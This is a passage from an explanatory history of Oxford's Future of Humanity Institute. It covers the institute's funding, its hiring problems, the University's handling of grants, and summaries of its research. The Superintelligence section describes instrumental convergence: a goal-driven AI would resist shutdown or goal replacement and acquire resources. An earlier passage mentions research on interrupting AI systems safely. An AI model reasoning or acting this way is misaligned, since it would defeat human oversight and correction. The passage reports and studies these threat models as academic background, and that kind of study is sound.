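| James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Starting and running FHI |
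| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | About £760,000 | Not specified |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | Grants to FHI researchers |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
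| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Reserves and junior staff |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m | Research scholars, biosecurity, AI governance and other work |

Sandberg puts the sources of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 at 60% Martin School, 20% Amlin and 20% private donors. These shares match the sums in the table only if the research grants are left out, including the EU's money for the human enhancement project, ENHANCE, for which he gives no figure. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) reports that at the end of that period FHI was raising and spending about £1 million a year and got most of its funding from academic grants, which Open Philanthropy called "lumpy and hard to predict". FHI had started on one patron's money, and for a few years it was funded much like other university research groups.

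Open Philanthropy's records broadly support both of its entries in the table. The 2017 grant was £1,620,452. For 2018, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) lists a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. This is slightly more than Sandberg's figure, perhaps because Open Philanthropy revised the amounts five times, most recently in January 2021. It had committed $12,250,810 of this total, or between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. The rest depended on successful hiring.

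According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donation was the largest in the Faculty's history, but only £6 million of the £13.3 million was committed up front. Anything that stopped FHI from hiring could therefore also stop some of the money from arriving. The same announcement says that the School funded FHI until 2015, while the School's page on FHI gives 2012, presumably because the announcement counts the Future of Technology programme.

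### How funding shaped the questions

FHI and the Uehiro Centre took on the cognitive enhancement part of the ENHANCE project. Sandberg says that FHI tried to produce the "deliverables" the project required while protecting space for the questions it really cared about. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, it produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than FHI's own priorities. In a footnote he quotes someone at FHI who blamed the institute's scattered output on a lack of unrestricted funds: "we have to chase academic funding pots".

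But FHI's researchers had their own interest in enhancement. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Sandberg kept working on the ethics of neuroscience after FHI wound down its enhancement research around 2010. The EU's money probably changed how much time FHI spent on enhancement, and made it write in a form that suited the project, but it didn't introduce the topic.

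Amlin is a better example of a funder that brought its own research question. A caption in Sandberg's history names seven members of the joint team on insurance risk in January 2014, which must have been a good part of FHI's research staff. They studied cognitive biases among insurers and the mathematical models that insurers share, and produced a scoring system for systemic risk in 2015. FHI then handed the work to a collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. Ough writes that FHI was obliged to do insurance research "in the early days", but the funding began in 2013, eight years after FHI opened. He adds that Sandberg found the project fascinating, though Sandberg may not have chosen it himself.

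Sandberg believes that this agreement with a reinsurance company was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. The Faculty accepted it without a precedent to follow, for research that a business meant to use. It probably would not have done so if it had a settled dislike of applied work or if its office had been unable to handle such work.

The source of a grant and the looseness of its brief didn't always predict how abstract FHI's work would be. The Martin School's second round of money came with a much looser brief, much like one FHI might have written for itself, to analyse long-range technological change and its possible social effects. Yet the programme led to one of the most concrete results FHI's funders paid for, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. The European Research Council funded a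 fairly theoretical project on how to improve on the precautionary principle when uncertainty is radical.

FHI's finances improved after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant raised FHI's unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, a little over a year's spending. FHI could then offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants. A researcher whose salary depends on the next application has good reason to choose a topic that a grant committee will recognise. Sandberg remembers having to write recognisably academic papers when money was short, and Ough reports that the pressure to publish in traditional ways fell over time. This fits the idea that a lack of money had caused much of the pressure.

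Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted, which is truer of the 2017 grant than of the 2018 awards. The largest parts of the 2018 awards were for recruiting to the Research Scholars Programme and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Open Philanthropy chose these purposes because of what it thought FHI lacked. In 2017 it had praised the "philosophical sophistication" of FHI's researchers but worried about their relatively limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy, and their somewhat limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology. An earlier grant had paid for Piers Millett to work on biosecurity.

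This assessment could lend some support to critics of housing FHI in the Faculty, since after 11 years there it was strong in philosophy and weak in policy. But Open Philanthropy did not blame the Faculty, and Bostrom had chosen most of the people at FHI. The remedy also worked inside the same Faculty for several years, as AI governance grew into FHI's largest team, partly because a funder wanted it to.

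### How FHI hired

Candidates for research posts at FHI had to satisfy an appointment panel that included Faculty members from outside the institute. FHI's researchers also had to produce work that other academics could understand. These requirements were sensible from the Faculty's point of view, since it employed FHI's staff and its name was on their work. They were presumably no great obstacle for someone with a list of journal articles, but someone whose best work was software or a report for a ministry would have had a harder time, even if Bostrom wanted to hire them.

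The system also favoured conventional careers. Sandberg complains that FHI found it impossible to hire people without the usual academic background of a postdoctoral researcher from an elite university. He says this harmed minorities and in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. The problem with credentials applies equally to philosophers, but it would matter most in policy and technology, where more of the good candidates have worked outside universities.

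Another difficulty was appointing senior candidates whose discipline belonged to a different faculty. Sandberg calls this nearly impossible to arrange but doesn't explain why. A panel of philosophers may have felt unable to judge an economist's record, and the economics department would have had little reason to share responsibility for a post it didn't control. Dafoe, the political scientist who set up the AI governance programme, is a fairly large exception given what his team became.

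New staff then had to fit into the University's pay structure. Bostrom told Ough about a man with a law doctorate from Yale who started at FHI as an unpaid intern, replacing paper in the office, and went on to a junior administrative job that paid "next to nothing". Bostrom meant this as praise for the man's dedication, but it also shows how much FHI relied on people who would accept far less than they could earn elsewhere. Economists and machine learning researchers give up more than philosophers do when they take a university salary, so the pay scales probably tilted the pool of applicants towards philosophy.

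Successful candidates usually received short contracts, and most were never offered an extension. Sandberg defends this practice on the grounds that dismissing anyone from the University was close to impossible, so only short contracts allowed FHI to take a chance on unusual people and part with those who didn't fit. He thinks the uncertainty also kept out careerists. It must have kept out others too, such as mid-career lawyers with permanent jobs and families, and the short contracts made the institute very vulnerable once the Faculty froze hiring. FHI itself wanted these contracts, so the Faculty isn't solely to blame for the harm they caused.

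A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI lost at least one new recruit because the Faculty moved too slowly.

Despite this system, by the end FHI employed many more people from other disciplines than from philosophy. Its doctoral scholarships went to students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. These students were already at Oxford, so FHI could support them without asking a philosophy panel to appoint them. Job applicants were another source of narrowness, besides the Faculty. Sandberg recalls that many were too attached to narrow topics and too uninterested in connecting their research with anyone else's, which is why FHI started the Research Scholars Programme. Any effect of the appointment rules was probably strongest among senior staff, who decide what an institute works on next.

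### Three troubled grants

One of FHI's administrators jokingly invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get a small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty. Sandberg stresses that the funder and the University had already approved the grant, so the emails concerned only the last step, which should have been the easiest.

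He does not give the grant's size, date or purpose. The count presumably includes FHI's own messages, and FHI's habit of skipping procedures may have caused some of the correspondence. But if a small grant could take that much work, small grants were hardly worth having. Open Philanthropy once gave FHI $30,000 for a survey of economists' predictions. Sums like that often fund surveys, workshops and pilot studies, whereas a salaried philosopher can work for years without needing a small grant.

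The 2018 awards created the opposite problem of more money than the office could handle. Spread over three years, the maximum came to about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what the whole institute had spent in 2017. Most of it could only be spent on people, and each appointment needed an advertisement, a panel and a contract. A large part remained unspent, but Sandberg doesn't say how much or which programmes lost the most. Some of the money may never have reached Oxford, since Open Philanthropy had made it conditional on hiring. The unspent money probably came disproportionately from the funding for the scholars, biosecurity and AI governance, which were the largest parts of the package.

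In 2021, after the freeze on fundraising had begun, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers, to be paid through the University. Either the freeze allowed exceptions or Open Philanthropy was more optimistic than FHI's staff. Other money bypassed the University. Open Philanthropy supported FHI's administration with $400,000 through a separate charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. In December 2022 the same charity received £1.5 million for the offices that FHI shared with other organisations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation* (2022). An outside charity could pay for rent and some administrative help, but it could not appoint anyone to a post at Oxford.

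The clearest loss of empirical work came during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who was at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led the Epidemic Forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19. The project's early results appear in a job advertisement, *Lead an ambitious COVID-19 forecasting project* (2020), which Ben Pace wrote mostly from conversations with its outgoing manager. In about three months the team made more than 3,000 forecasts and supplied analyses to senior health officials in regions with tens of millions of inhabitants. It also advised on where to hold trials of a major vaccine candidate, and its website peaked at 10,000 users a day.

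Kulveit next wanted to make medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned countries about a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for them, but the University found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) quotes Kulveit as calling this "quite frustrating". Kulveit thought universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and began to worry that they would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied.

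The aim was to warn of a second wave, so the offer probably came before the freeze of late 2020, and the University's ordinary rules were enough to stop it. Ough also attributes the difficulty to the University and doesn't mention the Faculty. A physics department would have faced the same central rules about outside contractors, although its administrators might have had more practice with them.

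Besides the refusal, the project faced the loss of its manager. According to the advertisement, Epidemic Forecasting had spun off from FHI as an independent project by the end of May 2020, so it presumably had more freedom to take money and hire. Its project manager wanted to move on to other work and was looking for a successor, and planned to start winding down their own involvement if nobody suitable came forward. Kulveit and Leech (2022), in *Case for emergency response teams*, say that a shortage of project managers was often the main bottleneck. They also propose setting up an organisation before the next emergency, with its legal paperwork done, so that it could receive money and hire people at once. That proposal evidently draws on Kulveit's experience at Oxford, but faster handling of grants would not have solved the project's need for a new manager.

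### Did empirical and policy work suffer more?

The Faculty's restrictions probably did shift FHI's research away from policy and toward more theoretical questions, though the evidence is limited. The forecasting grant was for data work. The largest parts of the 2018 package were for programmes that needed new people, two of them in fields close to policy. The AI governance team left in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions. Two of the programmes that Sandberg says began or expanded in FHI's final years were about the moral status of digital minds and the physical limits of what future civilisations could achieve. Both suited a few people with time to think. An institute under a hiring freeze would tend to move toward such work, whatever its host thought of policy research.

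The hiring freeze affected theoretical work too, because it stopped FHI from replacing junior philosophers as well as junior economists, and philosophers also had short contracts. Policy work continued. FHI's biosafety team worked on the pandemic, FHI helped to write a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks in 2021, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government. Before 2016, the Faculty had also handled an EU project and an agreement with a reinsurer. FHI was much smaller then, which suggests that the trouble had more to do with the volume of work than with the kind of research.

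The administrative burden seems to have fallen on teams, and only indirectly on empirical or policy research. Policy work did not always require the Faculty to hire anyone. For example, Ord could advise the UN Secretary-General's office, and he and several colleagues could speak to Parliament. A theoretical project with a dozen new posts would have run into the same delays as a forecasting team. But large teams are much more common in empirical research than in philosophy, so slow administration could still favour philosophy even if administrators were neutral about the topics.

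### The Schwarzman gift and its permanent posts

The Ethics Institute began with far more institutional support. Schwarzman, the chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million in 2019. In *Interview with John Tasioulas*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the institute's first director calls it the largest single donation to Oxford since the Renaissance. The gift was mainly for a new building for nearly all of the University's humanities departments, but it also covered a cultural programme and the Ethics Institute. Tasioulas does not say how much was for the institute, and the total does not indicate the institute's budget, since the building must account for a large part of the money.

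*Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, from Oxford's humanities research centre, TORCH, introduces a team of seven philosophers. The core of the team was three philosophers with senior or established posts. Tasioulas was a moral and legal philosopher from King's College London, and Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown became associate professors, with tutorial fellowships at Hertford College and Jesus College respectively. Carina Prunkl, who came from FHI, and Ted Lechterman were postdoctoral fellows, and the other two members were doctoral students who had yet to start.

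The Institute for Ethics in AI was planned from the start as an institute grounded in philosophy, so its appointment of philosophers was not simply the Faculty favouring its own. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a scientist, led the original proposal and chaired the steering group. The vice-chancellor and the head of the Humanities Division also backed the institute, and both praised the appointments in the announcement. FHI never had that sort of plan or backing, and had to ask for each new post, usually with a deadline from a funder.

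Tasioulas says that the institute's members do not depend on "soft money", meaning temporary grants. He describes five posts at associate professor or professor level, of which the institute had filled three by the time of the interview. It was advertising the fourth, for a moral philosopher attached to St Edmund Hall, and he expected the fifth to be in political science or law. There were also four postdoctoral fellows. He thinks established posts free people to pursue whatever interests them and ensure that Oxford's philosophers accept them as real colleagues. Otherwise, he says, they would be engaged in "parallel play", like kindergarten children who play next to each other but not together. The phrase also describes FHI's position in the Faculty fairly well.

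He also says that the institute had already appointed a social scientist, Katya Hertog, who studies the effect of AI on work, especially domestic work. If her post was one of the five, as seems likely, the Ethics Institute had made within a few years the sort of appointment that Sandberg considered nearly impossible. Both institutes had the same host, so a rule against outsiders can't be the whole explanation. Secure funding probably helped, because another department risks much less by sharing a post when the money won't run out in three years.

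Permanent posts offer some protection from donors, since a permanent professor can displease a benefactor more safely than a researcher who needs a new contract. Véliz said when she was appointed that the institute's research would be "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech". Her promise concerned technology companies, not Schwarzman, who had paid for the institute. Neither the announcement nor Tasioulas's interview describes any terms in the gift that would limit Schwarzman's influence over appointments or research.

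The posts limit the Ethics Institute's flexibility in hiring. A tutorial fellow at an Oxford college normally teaches the college's undergraduates, whereas FHI's researchers had no teaching duties. A college that needs someone to teach moral philosophy will want a moral philosopher, even if the institute would one day prefer an economist or a specialist in surveys. Tasioulas mentions with pleasure that the person at St Edmund Hall would in effect succeed Susan Hurley, a philosopher who had once taught him. Bostrom had complained about this habit of replacing one philosopher with another, but the Ethics Institute accepted it and got jobs that would outlast any single grant.

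## What the Future of Humanity Institute studied

FHI changed topics several times in 19 years, as Bostrom and his colleagues came to think that other topics mattered more. For most of that time, abstract, distant and normative questions took up a shrinking share of its research, although the two works that did most to define the institute are highly abstract. That share should have grown if the Faculty had been pulling them towards such questions.

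### From enhancement to AI governance

The wording on FHI's website, which Sandberg collected in an appendix to his history, roughly tracks these changes. In October 2005 FHI planned to study how new technology might change human beings, which fitted the project on human enhancement it was about to start. By 2007 the subject had widened to "big picture questions for humanity", including how to respond to radical change. The 2008 and 2010 versions blandly promised good scholarship and careful thinking. In 2011 FHI wanted to clarify the choices that would shape humanity's long-term future, and its staff said at a strategy meeting that the institute was mainly about improving that future. In 2014 they noted that they should perhaps also mention understanding it.

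After a 2016 website redesign, FHI gave three tests for choosing a research question. The question had to be critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected by other researchers, and FHI needed some idea of how to make progress on it. From 2017, its stated aim was to explore what people can do now to ensure a long and flourishing future.

None of these versions of the mission statement contains the words philosophy, AI or existential risk. The first version already took a long view, and FHI published it before the Faculty had much time to influence it. The emphasis later moved from understanding the future towards acting on it. Mission statements are partly publicity, and Sandberg thinks the goals stayed fairly clear throughout, but one would not expect this shift if the Faculty had favoured pure theory.

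FHI's early research on human enhancement applied philosophy to practical questions. One example is the "reversal test", which Bostrom and Ord published in the journal *Ethics* in 2006. Suppose someone objects to a drug that would make people more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. If the objector rejects that too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one, and they need to explain why it would happen to be. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect a bias towards the status quo. FHI later left the subject because existential risk and AI seemed more urgent, and because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions.

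Existential risk raised a problem of method, since nobody can observe a run of human extinctions and count them. Around the time that CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg studied the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the planet. They pointed out that a very low estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. If X is the catastrophe and A is the proposition that the safety argument is sound, then

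P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety argument might put a risk at one in a billion but have a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the risk would be one in ten thousand given such a mistake, the overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the official figure. These numbers are illustrative, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied the method to an accelerator that was about to start running, and concluded that earlier safety analyses of accelerators were somewhat flawed.

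AI gradually came to dominate FHI's research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong later worked with Laurent Orseau of the AI company DeepMind on how an operator could interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption, and they presented this work at an AI conference in 2016. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers began to publish at such conferences partly to answer AI practitioners who doubted that AI safety contained any real science. This part of FHI's work therefore had to satisfy computer scientists, whether or not it satisfied philosophers.

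From 2017, FHI also studied AI governance and expanded its biosecurity research. Its staff attended a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva that December, and later studied how investigators might trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. During the pandemic, Jan Brauner and colleagues compared the measures 41 countries took against COVID-19. They reported in *Science* that closing schools and limiting gatherings had large effects, while stay-at-home orders added relatively little to the other measures.

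The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) continued its abstract research. Its publication list includes papers from 2018 onwards on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe and on whether value has an upper limit. It also includes a paper on the entropy of black holes by Prunkl and Timpson, the Faculty chair whom several former staff blame for the worsening relationship. The paper probably grew out of Prunkl's earlier work in the philosophy of physics and has no obvious bearing on humanity's future, but it shows that at least one FHI researcher had an ordinary academic collaboration with Timpson.

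### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much value is lost by delaying the settlement of space. His argument has three main premises: an advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of people around other stars, their lives would be worth living, and the value of lives adds up, so that a happy life counts for just as much however many others exist and whenever it is lived. Bostrom thinks the last premise can be relaxed somewhat, as long as a significant part of what matters adds up in this way.

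He based his estimate of the number of lives on the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. With 10¹⁰ people around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, more than ten trillion lives are lost with every second of delay. The loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second if the people are computer simulations of human minds. By one estimate, the resources around a star could power 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain may need only 10¹⁷.

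This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the galaxies stay usable for T years and yield value at a steady rate, and that humanity has a probability p of surviving to settle them. The expected value is then proportional to pT. Suppose also that humanity can raise p by one percentage point by waiting d years. Waiting is better if

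(p + 0.01)(T − d) > pT,

or equivalently if d < 0.01T / (p + 0.01). Since a probability can't be greater than 1, any delay shorter than 0.01T is worth accepting. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if T is only one billion, 0.01T is 10 million years. If humanity's chance of survival is one half after the improvement, the acceptable delay doubles to 20 million years. Bostrom gives the result, a delay of over 10 million years, without the algebra.

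The number of stars and the number of people living around each one cancel out in this comparison. A reader who doubts that simulated minds are possible can still accept it if they agree that value accumulates over very long periods. A standard utilitarian should therefore put reducing existential risk ahead of almost everything else.

Bostrom himself raises the main objection, that failing to be born harms nobody. On a "person-affecting" view, we have obligations to people who exist or will exist, but no obligation to create merely possible people. Human extinction would then be bad because it cuts lives short, by an average of perhaps 40 years for each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He grants that extinction would then be a very important concern, but in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so other causes could compete with it.

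He replies that some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, for example if researchers learn to halt ageing. Because technological forecasts have been so unreliable, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. Even a 1% chance of billions of years of life in superb conditions could be worth an astronomical amount to the people who have it. Extinction would take that chance away, so it is again far worse than a loss of 40 years each.

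The reply works only if extra resources keep improving one person's life almost without limit. Bostrom admits that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but he thinks future technology may offer better ways of turning wealth into wellbeing. He also accepts that a person-affecting utilitarian has a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful, because people who hope to benefit in person must not die of old age first. For such a utilitarian, safety no longer automatically comes before speed.

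"Astronomical Waste" is abstract, distant and normative, so it fits the stereotype of a philosopher's interests. It also complicates the argument, based on Bostrom's early papers, that his questions came before the host. Bostrom wrote it before FHI existed, but he was already at Oxford on a postdoctoral award, and he thanks the Oxford philosophers John Broome and Roger Crisp for their comments. His interest in the subject does predate Oxford, though. In 1997, as a doctoral student in London, he wrote a paper predicting that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024.

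### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that greatly exceed human abilities in almost every field. Its central warning is based partly on two theses he set out in a 2012 paper.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. In principle, a machine could be brilliant at all of these and have no goal except to make as many paperclips as possible.

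The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A machine built to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone switches it off or replaces its goal. It will make more if it becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires more raw materials. Much the same is true of a machine built to prove theorems. A machine could therefore come into conflict with people even if no one gave it a hostile goal.

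Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis because they think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. But Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not require this kind of rationality. A machine that planned extremely well without being moved by moral reasons could be dangerous whether or not we call it rational.

Both theses are narrower than they may seem. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. If it is true, nobody can rely on intelligence alone to make a machine behave well, but it doesn't show how likely a particular method of building AI is to produce a bad goal. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that plan towards goals, and only where resisting control or gathering resources would help. A system with a small task and an hour to finish it might gain nothing from either.

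To conclude that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe, one also has to show that people will build machines of the dangerous kind, that they will fail to give them safe goals, and that at least one machine will become too powerful to correct. Bostrom argues for these steps separately, and they depend much more on facts about technology and companies. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer who joined FHI in 2011, raised an important objection to this case, the best-known one for worrying about superintelligent agents, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of specialised services, with little need for a single agent pursuing its own goals. Sandberg thinks the report anticipated many later developments in language models.

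Neither thesis is normative, since both concern how possible machines would behave. The core of *Superintelligence* was abstract and seemed distant in 2014, but it fits the third part of the claim about the Faculty poorly.

### Surveys of AI experts

Bostrom and Vincent Müller also surveyed experts on when such machines might arrive. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results from four groups, surveyed in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Both men are philosophers, and they did this research in a philosophy faculty.

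The next survey had a larger and more systematic sample. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Most of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, and the team fitted a curve to them. The average curve gave a 10% probability within nine years and 50% within 45 years, or by about 2061.

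The answers varied widely with the question and the respondent. When the team asked some of the researchers about the automation of every occupation, they gave it a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, although an occupation is presumably a set of tasks. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass people at all tasks in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

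The team also compared its respondents with a random sample of researchers who had not replied. The two groups were similar in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This makes a large bias less likely, but researchers with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more likely to reply.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, extending it to six publication venues and receiving 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Respondents now gave machines a 50% chance of surpassing people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022 the date had been 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years earlier in one year after barely changing in the six years after 2016. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the last two surveys. The date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation also moved earlier,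 from 2164 to 2116, but was still much later than the date for tasks.

Even the question format affected the answers. Respondents who named a date for a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. An average that depends this much on the format can't be a precise forecast. The change over time is better evidence, because all three surveys combined the same two formats.

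By 2023 the project had left FHI, and none of the 2024 paper's seven authors listed it as an affiliation. The Faculty had housed the survey team, but the team had included people with other employers from the beginning. The 2017 paper had five authors, three of whom gave FHI as an affiliation. One of them, Dafoe, also belonged to Yale's political science department, as did a fourth author, Baobao Zhang.

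All these dates are now mainly of historical interest. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, surveyed its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and described the survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The survey's definition required AI to surpass the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

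That November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median expert expected the best AI to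 score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

These forecasts also make FHI's work seem less distant. When FHI hired its first AI safety researchers in 2011, they seemed to be preparing for something decades away. If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right, that research concerned the near future by the time FHI closed, and FHI had guessed better than most how soon some seemingly remote questions would become practical.

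### Security threats, China and the windfall clause

FHI's governance team and its collaborators mostly studied much shorter timescales. In February 2017 they held a workshop in Oxford with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The workshop led to a report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Seven of its 26 authors gave FHI as an affiliation, and others worked at Cambridge, OpenAI and security think tanks. The report covers only deliberate attacks, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

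"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" mainly argues that AI can make attacks cheaper. A criminal who wants to trick people into revealing passwords can send one crude message to millions of people or write a few convincing ones for chosen victims. AI can write the convincing messages in bulk, so more people can afford to attack more targets. The paper applies similar reasoning to physical attacks, such as swarms of small drones, and to politics, where AI could make surveillance and personalised propaganda cheaper.

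Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers should consider misuse when they decide what to work on. The field should also borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should take part in the discussion. These suggestions are sensible but very general. The report was concrete and near-term, but it relied on expert judgement and examples more than on new data. Brundage's contact address was at Oxford's philosophy faculty, though nothing in the report's contents indicated this.

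In the same year Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral student in international relations, published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* through FHI. He compared China with the United States on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and combined the measures into an index on which China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China was ahead only on access to data. Ding also challenged the idea that the central government controlled everything, arguing that ministries, local governments and companies had their own interests. The scores describe 2018 and depend on which measures Ding chose and how he weighted them. But the report answered a factual question that mattered to governments at the time, and Sandberg credits it with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between the two countries.

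Zhang and Dafoe also surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 about their attitudes to AI and how governments and companies should manage it. The survey was ordinary political science, supported by an institute in a philosophy faculty.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's total economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about 0.21% of world output, or roughly a tenth of its profits.

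O'Keefe and colleagues argued that companies might agree because the promise would bring goodwill now, while the chance of ever having to pay seemed small. But a promise that seems unlikely to come due may not show much commitment, and a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying it. Although the clause is a concrete rule, it rests on a view about who should benefit from AI and would apply only in circumstances that may never arise.

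### A count of the later technical reports

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists eight numbered technical reports from 2019 to 2022. The table sorts them by the three parts of the claim about the Faculty. The labels and counts are this reference's own, based on each report's title and main subject. "Policy" includes the design of concrete rules or institutions, and "neither" covers technical and conceptual work on what AI systems could be like.

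| Report | Abstract or concrete | Horizon | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-1: Drexler on AI as a collection of services | Abstract | Distant | Neither |
| 2020-1: Nelson and Lewis on a UK biosecurity institute | Concrete | Near | Policy |
| 2021-1: Ord on how the UK government manages risk | Concrete | Near | Policy |
| 2021-2: Newberry and Ord on moral uncertainty | Abstract | None in particular | Normative |
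| 2021-3: Drexler on a language for intelligent machines | Abstract | Near | Neither |
| 2022-1: Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock on forecasting existential risk | Concrete | Distant | Empirical |
| 2022-2: Sandberg and Jedlovszky on defining happiness | Abstract | None in particular | Normative |
| 2022-3: Sandberg and Jedlovszky on happiness and new industrial technology | Concrete | Near | Empirical |

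Four of the eight later reports are abstract, two are distant and two are normative. Four are empirical or about policy. None is abstract, distant and normative at once, and three are concrete, near and empirical or about policy. By this count, the later reports do not fit the profile that critics of housing the institute in a philosophy faculty would expect.

A list of eight reports is only suggestive. Several could be classified differently, and moving just one changes a category's share by more than 12 percentage points. Drexler's 2021 report, for instance, could count as distant because it describes machines that nobody had built. Drexler, Ord and Sandberg wrote or co-wrote six of the eight, so the counts reflect their interests more than the whole institute's. FHI also used the series for papers that were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal. The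 series therefore leaves out most of FHI's journal articles, both philosophical and empirical, and much of the governance team's work.

The timing of the two policy proposals is weak evidence that the hiring freeze hurt policy work. They appeared in 2020 and 2021, and none followed in 2022. The pandemic may explain this just as well, since it created a sudden demand for proposals about biosecurity and national risk.

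### Criticism of the long horizon

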